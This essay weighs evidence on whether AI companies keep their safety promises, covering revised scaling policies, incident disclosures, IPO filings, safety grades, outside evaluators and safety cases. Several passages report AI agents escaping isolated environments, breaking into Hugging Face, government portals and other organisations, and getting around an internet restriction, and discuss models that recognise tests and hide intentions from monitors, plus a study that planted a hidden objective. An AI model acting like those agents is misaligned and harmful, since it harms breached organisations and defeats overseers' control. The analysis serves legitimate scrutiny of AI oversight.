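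Under Spence's condition, a large reward makes an act less informative. If the delay accounted for only a tenth of the rise, it was worth $19 billion to shareholders, more than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. An insincere company might well delay for six weeks to gain that much. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but outsiders can't estimate how much money the delay cost, and Anthropic could keep selling its existing models in the meantime.

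The delay may have caused less than a tenth of the rise. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists other possible causes, including rumours of good revenue in November, reports of an upcoming Anthropic announcement about encryption, and the shares' entry into the global MSCI indices that evening, which makes funds that follow those indices buy them. How much a signal reveals also depends on the reward the company expected when it acted, and Amodei could hardly have counted on a rise of this size. The next company to announce a delay will have seen what happened to Anthropic's shares, so its announcement will be weaker evidence of sincerity.

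### If the sincerity is granted

Some readers set the question of motive aside. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto takes Amodei's worries at face value because he thinks the proposal has flaws even if Amodei is sincere. Assuming sincerity would make some of Anthropic's statements more credible, because a sincere company is more likely to publish bad results and to keep promises that nobody can check.

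But sincerity is little evidence that a company's safety work is good. A reward model's errors don't depend on its builders' motives, and a flaw can pass from one model to the next without anyone intending it. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out if he were wrong. The promise to stop is only as good as the tests that would change his mind, because a sincere company with poor tests would carry on without realizing it should stop.

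Insincerity also doesn't show that the work is bad. A company that paid for excellent tests just to impress investors would still have excellent tests, and other companies could copy them. The danger would come when managers had to decide whether to act on a test result and doing so would be expensive.

Motives are also hard to infer from conduct when a sincere company and a self-interested one would act the same way. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts recruits and customers and so pushes its competitors to be careful too. He says this works better for the company in the lead, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A sincere company with this strategy has good reason to build the best model in the world, but so does a company that only wants money, so releasing that model is no evidence for either motive. The two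 companies would act differently only when caution meant losing the lead and brought in no recruits, customers or shareholders to make up for it.

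## Company promises tested against company conduct

AI companies have had to choose several times between keeping a safety promise and protecting their money, computing power or competitive position. What each choice reveals depends on what the company gave up and on whether an insincere company, one that would release a model it thought unsafe, would have chosen differently.

### A fifth of the computing power

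In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had turned down the team's requests for chips even though the team never came close to using 20%. OpenAI said it would spread the members across its research groups to integrate their work more closely, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

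Keeping the promise would have meant withholding chips that the product teams wanted. OpenAI lost two well-known researchers and got some bad press for breaking it. An insincere company could easily have done the same, announcing a generous share, attracting recruits with it and then giving the chips to products. A sincere company might also have ended the arrangement if its managers had lost faith in the team's approach, but it would then have had no reason to hide how much computing power the team had received. If Fortune's sources are right, the pledge became washing once managers knew they were not keeping it and let the public go on believing it, whatever OpenAI intended in 2023.

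OpenAI also promised less than most people probably understood. The pledge was for 20% of the computing power it had in July 2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 units three years later, the pledge would still cover 20 units, or only 2% of the later total. It also had no yearly schedule, so in May 2024 OpenAI could have replied that most of the computing power was still to come.

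### Promises that changed before they came due

Anthropic has tended to revise its promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude 4 Opus under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not kept this promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", detailed tests to accompany those thresholds, and Obsolete found none. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF, but not in the main version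 history on its website.

Keeping this promise would have taken some researchers' time and perhaps delayed a release. Tests for dangers that no model yet poses are hard to design, so a sincere company might have missed the deadline too. But the company could easily have announced the change prominently.

Anthropic made the larger revision in February 2026. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that pledge for cases where Anthropic had no significant lead over its competitors, and introduced regular risk reports and published safety roadmaps. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

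The first argument is reasonable, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic had competitors and made the promise anyway. The promise probably helped Anthropic in the meantime, since Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. An insincere company would drop such a pledge just before it became hard to keep, but so would a sincere one that had come to think keeping it would only give a worse company the lead. We therefore learn little about Anthropic's motives from the change, but we do learn that a company can rewrite a voluntary pledge before it has to act on it.

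A law makes it harder for a company to rewrite its promises, but it may lead the company to write two documents. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and kept its own scaling policy. He takes this to mean that Anthropic will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and another "for real".

Other companies have also put their exceptions in writing. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI said so publicly and judged that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework made the company's adoption of some protections depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Meta used its framework to assess whether a model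 would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, so a danger that other models already posed might not count.

Such clauses make sense for each company individually, because safeguards on one model protect few people if an equally dangerous model is freely available. But together the clauses are fragile, because if four companies each keep a safeguard only while the other three do, one careless release can free all four to drop it.

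Altman took a firmer line in September 2026, writing that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also wrote that the older frameworks focused on deploying finished models, and that OpenAI now prepares a safety case before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. One way to check whether he meant what he wrote about competition is to see if OpenAI's next framework still has an exception for competitors' conduct.

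### Scores for sixteen companies

Critics and defenders can both pick cases that suit them, so a systematic count is useful. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) provide one in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments that companies began making to the White House in 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

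A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guarded its weights well but kept its methods secret would also score zero. Conversely, a company that publishes a lot can score well without doing much more than its competitors. OpenAI came first even though it had dissolved its Superalignment team, because the computing pledge was not among the eight commitments. The scores are better evidence of how far outsiders can check these promises than of how far companies keep them.

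### Refusing the Pentagon

The promises so far were easier to make than to keep. In early 2026 Anthropic faced immediate consequences for keeping two restrictions on Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, describes a months-long confrontation. It adds that Anthropic later warned investors that its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions affecting its staff.

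Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, just over 1% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports for the first half of the year. The label was a more serious threat because it could drive away other customers who work for the government. Anthropic also gained admirers, and Claude's phone app topped Apple's US download chart within days.

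An insincere company would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, which it could have done without much publicity. The consequences of refusing were hard to predict, and Anthropic could not count on being praised for it. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours and said it had kept similar limits, so the contrast between the two companies is less clear than it first looked. Of the cases here, Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence that it will make sacrifices for a principle. But the principle concerned what customers may do with Claude, so the refusal is weaker evidence that Anthropic would hold back a model it had doubts about, and no evidence that its alignment techniques work.

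### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI has stopped work several times since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Inc. Russia, it first paused training of one of the models involved and strengthened the isolated environment they had escaped from. In August it announced that it had suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until the end of the month. In September, after another agent got around an internet restriction during training, OpenAI paused other work that gave tools to its most capable models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its own researchers had concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

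The pauses are weak evidence of sincerity. After a public break-in at another company, OpenAI risked lawsuits, investigations and further break-ins if it carried on as before, so an insincere company would probably have paused too.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. OpenAI had found the problem in internal tests, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only six days earlier. Even so, OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions. The loss was also limited, since OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. About a month later, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz was already waiting for GPT-6.2 Astra.

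Altman also ruled out listing OpenAI on the stock market in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" amid the safety concerns, KJZZ reports. Giving up or postponing that much new capital could be a real sacrifice, but OpenAI had a financial reason to wait regardless of its views on safety. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) describes a falling market in which other companies were also postponing their listings.

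On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman added in a separate statement that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows. He gave no figure for the limits, so nobody could show that OpenAI had exceeded them. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that the post appeared hours after Amodei's second essay and jokes that it's a pity nobody is in a position to do something about the problem. The joke is fair to this essay, because OpenAI gave up less by publishing it than by pausing work and shelving a model.

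### Six weeks, 14 days and 100 people

Anthropic announced more specific measures the same day and moved the start of pre-training, the initial stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January, WPXI reports. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, so Anthropic has not stopped all work on capabilities.

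Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur says in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that most of the first group came from the teams that handle pre-training, reinforcement learning and running finished models. Senior researchers are scarce, so moving them is a real sacrifice. But with a big training run on hold, some of them probably had less to do, so Anthropic gave up less by moving them than it would have at another time.

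Some of the companies' new safety work also has commercial value. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, and plans to use similar ones to protect its algorithmic secrets. This security makes the public safer if a thief would have misused a dangerous model, but a company with no interest in safety would also protect its most valuable property.

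Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop a more powerful one. That is less than a quarter of the initial 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, with an exception for safety work. A sincere company might hesitate to wait the full period if its competitors don't. But if Anthropic already spent two weeks testing each new model before using it, the 14-day wait may add no delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Calling them experiments is more candid than making a pledge Anthropic might later withdraw, but it also gives outsiders little to hold the company to.

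The delayed releases are harder to judge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, accepting what Amodei calls "costly delays". IANS describes the measure more narrowly, as postponing some models that had not met Anthropic's standards. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay that called for slower progress, and it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The pause therefore applies to models the public has not seen, and outsiders can't tell how good they are or when Anthropic would otherwise have released them.

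Amodei says the outside evaluators promised in September have begun work at Anthropic. But Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full employee-like access it promised.

An insincere company could have announced all of these measures to help its reputation. Anthropic's decision in January on whether to extend the delay should be more informative. An extension would cost more than the first delay and would probably win less praise, so extending after disappointing safety results would be better evidence of sincerity than the original announcement was.

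### Who told whom, and when

Companies also choose when to report that something has gone wrong. In 2026 several had to report that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. KTVU lists the main cases.

| Company | What its models did | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI announced about a week later that its own systems were responsible |
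| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the result on 30 July |
| Meta | Broke into another company | Meta attributed the break-in to a misconfigured test |
| Google | Broke into three companies in May | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had inquired |

Anthropic's disclosure is the most creditable of the four because the company looked for bad news and published what it found. The timing weakens this a little, since the announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, when people were bound to wonder whether other companies' models had done the same thing and silence had become suspicious. But an insincere company could have avoided finding anything to hide by not searching.

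Google's case looks worse. At least 110 days passed between the break-ins and the disclosure, and the company spoke only after a newspaper asked. It isn't clear from KTVU's account when Google learned of the break-ins, and it can't be blamed for keeping quiet about something it didn't know.

OpenAI's handling of a breach of Australia's Medicare portal avoids that uncertainty. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks later. Such a delay can be innocent, since it takes time to work out which system did what. When the research lab Transluce reported attempts to hack a Canadian government website, it would not confidently attribute them to OpenAI's agents, although the tactics looked similar. But a website's owner can change its passwords and check its records without knowing who broke in, so a company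 that put the victim first would send a warning at once and explain later. Waiting mostly protects the company by giving it time to prepare its account.

For this reason, the date a company warns the victim is more informative than the date of its public statement. A company can have good reasons to delay the public statement, for instance if other attackers could use the weakness before anyone has fixed it. Those reasons seldom apply to telling the victim in private.

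### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October, Anthropic published the prospectus for its IPO. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so it is useful to compare Anthropic's with what the company tells everyone else.

The content of the risk warnings in an IPO filing is more useful than their number, which is not very revealing. Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But companies going public commonly list many risks, as the IPO expert Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Disclosing a danger makes it harder for shareholders who lose money to sue over it, so even a company that cared nothing about safety would have good reason to mention extinction.

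| Subject | To the public | To investors |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mythos Preview appeared to be Anthropic's best-aligned model | A model's awareness of tests is a "significant limitation" on assessing its safety |
| Releasing models | With the right choices, the risks can be very small | Releases depend on judgement calls, and the safeguards may prove inadequate |
| Slowing down | The whole frontier must slow down | Apart from hosting evaluators, Anthropic will not do so alone, on Mowshowitz's reading |
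| Self-improvement | The law should limit its speed | It is the core of the business plan, on Mowshowitz's reading |

Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* quotes the statement about testing from a draft of the prospectus, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the statement about releases. In both rows, investors get the more cautious version, but the two versions are compatible because a model can be the best aligned so far according to tests that have a serious limitation. Anthropic's public technical reports also contain warnings, so the contrast is between the prospectus and the company's headlines.

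Anthropic told investors and the public much the same thing about slowing down, since the September essay also committed it to acting alone only on evaluators. Then, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay training on its own. This was more than Mowshowitz had expected from the October filing, which he thought played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Either Anthropic changed its plans in the five weeks between the filing and the announcement, or it had not told investors everything. The delay is equally cautious in both cases, but if Anthropic withheld something, its statements to investors would be a less reliable guide to what it will do.

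The last row of the table shows the most serious tension. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic intends to "close the loop", so that its models improve their own successors, and will lose to its rivals if it can't. In the same filing, quoted by CBS News, Anthropic warns that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". Amodei tries to resolve this by distinguishing AI that helps people with development from AI that builds its successor without them, and asks for a speed limit on the second. The distinction is coherent, but a company that expects to lose without faster self-improvement has a strong incentive to classify as much of that work as possible as helping people. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while it admits that capability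 could outpace safety.

The prospectus also contains information about who could make Anthropic keep a promise. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders collectively hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and they and the employees together can overrule the trust. So outside shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to keep or abandon an expensive safety measure.

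Some critics object to Anthropic building AI at all. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judges from years of weighing corporate claims that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark are not faking their concern. He also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that the staff are worried but accuses the company of "tractability washing". Shapira means that by building AI, Anthropic makes the problem look manageable and so makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. Anthropic could not answer this charge by keeping its promises, because the charge depends on whether the alignment problem is manageable, not on whether the company is honest.

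### Reading shares and delays

Outsiders who can't judge a company's safety work often look at the resources it receives. The company decides what counts as safety when it reports the share of computing power spent on it, so the figure is easier to fake than it seems. If it counts RLHF that makes a chatbot more agreeable, it can report a large share without changing anything it does. The measure can also be unfair to careful companies, since some good safety research needs many people and few chips. A published figure would be more useful if the company also listed the main projects behind it and used the same definition every year.

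Staff numbers have similar problems. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's headcount as about 5,300 at the end of September. If the "dozens" who moved to safety work earlier were 50 people, then about 150 have moved in all, or 3% of the company. That figure leaves out everyone who already worked on safety, so it can't be compared with the total share of staff working on safety at another company. It also counts a new recruit and a senior team leader the same, and doesn't account for people who return to their old jobs in January. Critics of safety-washing have long pointed out that a company can enlarge a safety team without giving it any power.

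Counts of problems found are even easier to misread. Anthropic reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur says Amodei considered this representative of what AI-assisted searches were finding across the industry. Anthropic's systems could have been unusually weak, or it could have searched unusually well. A company that reported only 100 issues might have had better systems or might have barely searched.

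The cost of a six-week delay is hard to estimate. According to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years. Spread evenly, that is between $5 billion and $7 billion for six weeks. Anthropic would waste that much only if all its chips stood idle, but it can use the chips it had reserved for training to serve customers or run smaller experiments. The direct cost may therefore be very small, and the main harm to Anthropic is lost time against competitors.

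How much a six-week delay matters depends on how fast the company is moving. WPXI reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped improving its models for six weeks would give up as much progress as it would have made in 12 weeks the year before. Anthropic hasn't stopped, so it is giving up less. Safety researchers still get only six extra weeks, so the faster pace doesn't make the delay more useful to them unless AI also speeds up their work.

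A delay is also hard to verify if outsiders didn't know the original schedule. A company whose new data centre was late could present the later start as caution, and nobody outside would know. Anthropic may well have been ready to start in November, but the public learned of that date and the delay at the same time. If companies told an outside evaluator in advance when they planned to start each large training run, the evaluator could check whether a later delay was a choice.

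## What outside evaluators and auditors can establish

Outside evaluators can examine an AI company's practices, the behaviour of its models, or its argument that a system is safe. A good result on one doesn't carry over to the others. A company with careful practices can still build an unsafe model, and a model that behaves well in tests may fail under more demanding conditions.

### Grades for nine companies

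The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade the practices of nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute gave the experts evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and then averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Existential safety |
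|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The last column covers a company's strategy for preventing a catastrophe from much more capable AI, along with its monitoring and safety research. The institute writes in its summary that no company scores above a C− in this area, but the best grade in its table is a D+.

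Letter grades can make small differences look important. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI, which had a C+ in the previous edition, fell 0.02 points short. If all areas and reviewers count equally, that score is the average of 42 grades, and raising three of them from C to C+ would have been enough. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too wide for such small differences in grading to matter.

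A bigger limitation is the evidence, which consisted of public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. A company with good safeguards that it keeps secret would get a poor grade, a problem that also affected the scores for the White House commitments. One of the 37 indicators is whether the company engaged with the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. Four more are sets of public safety benchmarks, some of which may partly measure capability.

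The index is most useful for learning who holds authority in a lab, which no test of a model could show. The reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that recommends safeguards. Anyone can confirm this power in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which lets leadership approve or reject the group's recommendations, overseen by a board committee. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which internal body, if any, can halt a deployment without the agreement of top executives. But documents don't show how managers use their powers, and OpenAI's leaders may seldom or never have overruled the group. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July.

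Anthropic could truthfully advertise that independent experts ranked it first for safety. But the same experts gave it a C+ overall and a D+ for preventing a catastrophe, so the advertisement would be safety-washing if customers took it to mean that the experts thought Anthropic's safety was good.

### What METR agreed to

Outside evaluators need a company's permission to see what it doesn't publish. METR, a non-profit that measures how fast models improve, assessed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) whether AI agents inside a company could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited chains of thought. They also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

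METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could publish, but they had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

The terms also protected the companies. Each could withdraw at any time before approving its information for publication, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. Each could also have private information removed or made anonymous. METR noted such a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting details without any note.

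If companies can silently leave an assessment, the published report can mislead readers even if every word in it is true. Suppose 16 companies join, four of them have a serious problem, and two of those four drop out. The report would find the problem at 2 of 14 companies, or 14%, when the true figure is 25%. Perhaps nobody left METR's pilot, but readers can't know. Publishing the list of participants before the work starts would easily solve this problem.

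METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that these influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, as any careful editor might. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is a more serious omission for customers and legislators, who often want to know which company is more careful.

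### Alfour's case against evaluators

In *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations* (2026), Gabriel Alfour argues that organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute do more harm than good. He advises ControlAI, an advocacy group he recommends funding instead. He first argues that a test result prevents harm only if someone has to act on it. He says that no regulation requires this and that, as far as he knows, no external evaluation has forced a company to hold back a model.

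Alfour was wrong to say there were no regulations. Commenters named three: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But his more important claim was that no outside evaluation had blocked a model, and nobody in the discussion gave a counterexample. The commenters' better reply was that legislating is easier once evaluators have worked out how to test a model, because a law then only has to make the testing compulsory.

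Alfour also thinks evaluators reverse the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so he would make companies prove that their research is safe before continuing. Evaluators instead let the work continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. One commenter compared this with American drug law, which did not make manufacturers prove that a drug was both safe and effective until 1962, after a disaster and decades of weaker rules. In the commenter's view, the public has to persuade legislators first, and evaluations help prepare for that.

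The drug example explains who bears the burden of proof today, but it doesn't show who should. Alfour's point matters most when a company presents an outside test as proof that its system is safe. The AI Security Institute says that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe", so a company that presents them this way is claiming more than the institute did.

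Alfour's last charge is that evaluators are not independent. His evidence includes staff who moved between evaluators and AI companies, and an American official who once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. Commenters called this guilt by association and said the field is small and financial regulators also hire from banks. His evidence about contracts is stronger. METR's chief executive said in an interview that some of its early work was under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had no formal permission to alert anyone if it found something concerning. She would not describe that work as meaningful oversight. Alfour adds that insiders have told him they would lose access to models if they criticised a company in public, but he doesn't name them.

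An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill is more likely to leave something out than to invent a good result. It risks losing that goodwill when it publishes criticism, so its criticism deserves more weight than its silence.

### An audit with a known answer

When an ordinary independent audit finds nothing, nobody knows whether the model is sound or the auditors missed something. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, avoided this uncertainty by planting a problem. They trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models used in training, an objective it would not readily reveal. Then they asked several teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model.

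The teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only send the model messages and read its replies did not. A company's announcement that "independent experts tested our model" could refer to either kind of access, so it helps to know which kind the experts had.

Because the researchers knew the right answer, they were testing the auditors as well as the model. A clean audit is stronger evidence when auditors find real problems more often. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that auditors never raise false alarms. A clean audit lowers that chance to about 6% if auditors find 75% of hidden objectives, but only to about 18% if they find 10%.

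The experiment doesn't establish which figure applies to audits of commercial models. It involved only one model and a few teams. Researchers deliberately trained the objective into the model, which leaves traces in the training data that an unintended flaw might not leave. Evaluation awareness could also make a more capable model harder to audit. More such experiments would help, especially if some of the models had no planted flaw, because auditors who report a problem in every model aren't useful.

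### Arguments on paper

Even a skilled auditor can test only what a model does now, under test conditions. Concluding that the model will be safe in use also requires an argument. Other industries call this a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aerospace, carmaking and healthcare have since used them.

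A safety case is useful because its writers must state the steps between the evidence and the conclusion. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for AI that skips these steps and attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Low scores on hacking tests would support that claim only with further premises, such as that the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would and gave the model equally good tools. An auditor can question these premises once they are written down.

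Estimates of overall risk also depend on whether safeguards fail independently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. Suppose each layer fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000. But suppose that one time in 100, a single cause defeats every layer, such as a model that recognises tests and hides its intentions from monitors. The chance of complete failure is then about 1%, roughly 100 times as high. An auditor who only tested the layers separately could not tell which estimate was right.

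Feakins and colleagues have a broader objection to safety cases for AI. Most of these cases are about the decision to deploy a finished model, and argue in effect that the model is safe because tests found no serious problem. Aerospace engineers test engines too, for example by checking what happens when one hits a bird, but their safety case also covers their design decisions, and they keep revising it until the engine goes out of service. Similarly, a safety case for an AI system should explain how its developers tried to prevent deception during training, as well as report that they found none afterwards.

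Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become a bureaucratic exercise, used to justify a decision someone has already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has warned that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risks is the purpose of a proper safety case, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies mainly to the versions AI researchers have developed. Both views could be right. A team that has to argue for the safety of its own model has an incentive to look for supporting evidence, so the process needs someone whose job is to look for evidence that the model is unsafe.

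### OpenAI's rules for itself

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says the company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety case for a training run. After a team writes its safety case, someone from another team looks for weaknesses and separately assesses the risk in a dissent report, and the first team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the safety lead and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI would also give auditors enough access to check the case, and would publish the findings of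 its investigations into serious incidents.

Giving each reviewer a veto makes a dangerous run easier to stop than a majority vote would. Suppose three reviewers would each independently object to such a run half the time. At least one would object 87.5% of the time, but a majority would object only 50% of the time. The advantage disappears if they all object to the same runs, which is a real possibility because they work for the same company and may be under the same pressure to release a model.

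The proposal also includes rules that outsiders could audit without judging whether a model is aligned. OpenAI would store records of its agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, and would automatically pause a run if staff didn't respond to an urgent alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment.

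In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks the full version would put the field far ahead of where it was, though he isn't sure it would be enough. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage. It added that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, which doesn't commit the group to doing so. The dissent reports would be the best evidence that these safety cases are more than paperwork. If OpenAI published some of them with the first team's responses, outsiders could see whether the objections were serious and whether any had changed a decision.

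### Evaluators inside the company

Four arrangements for outside scrutiny show how much depends on who is in charge.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | What the company must disclose | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI | What the agreements cover, with redactions before publication | OpenAI |
| White House Accord | The company | Findings to a committee of its own board | The company |
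| EU AI Act | The European Commission, for its own evaluations | Documents and access to the model, if the Commission demands them | The Commission, within the EU |
| US law on deceptive claims | Nobody, since the law requires no evaluation | Evidence for the claim, if investigators demand it | Nobody, though a court can stop the claim |

OpenAI signed agreements with its four evaluators on 16 November 2026. They are Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners and quotes Apollo's terms. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and will publish two reports that assess four claims:

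1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not lead models to do so.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

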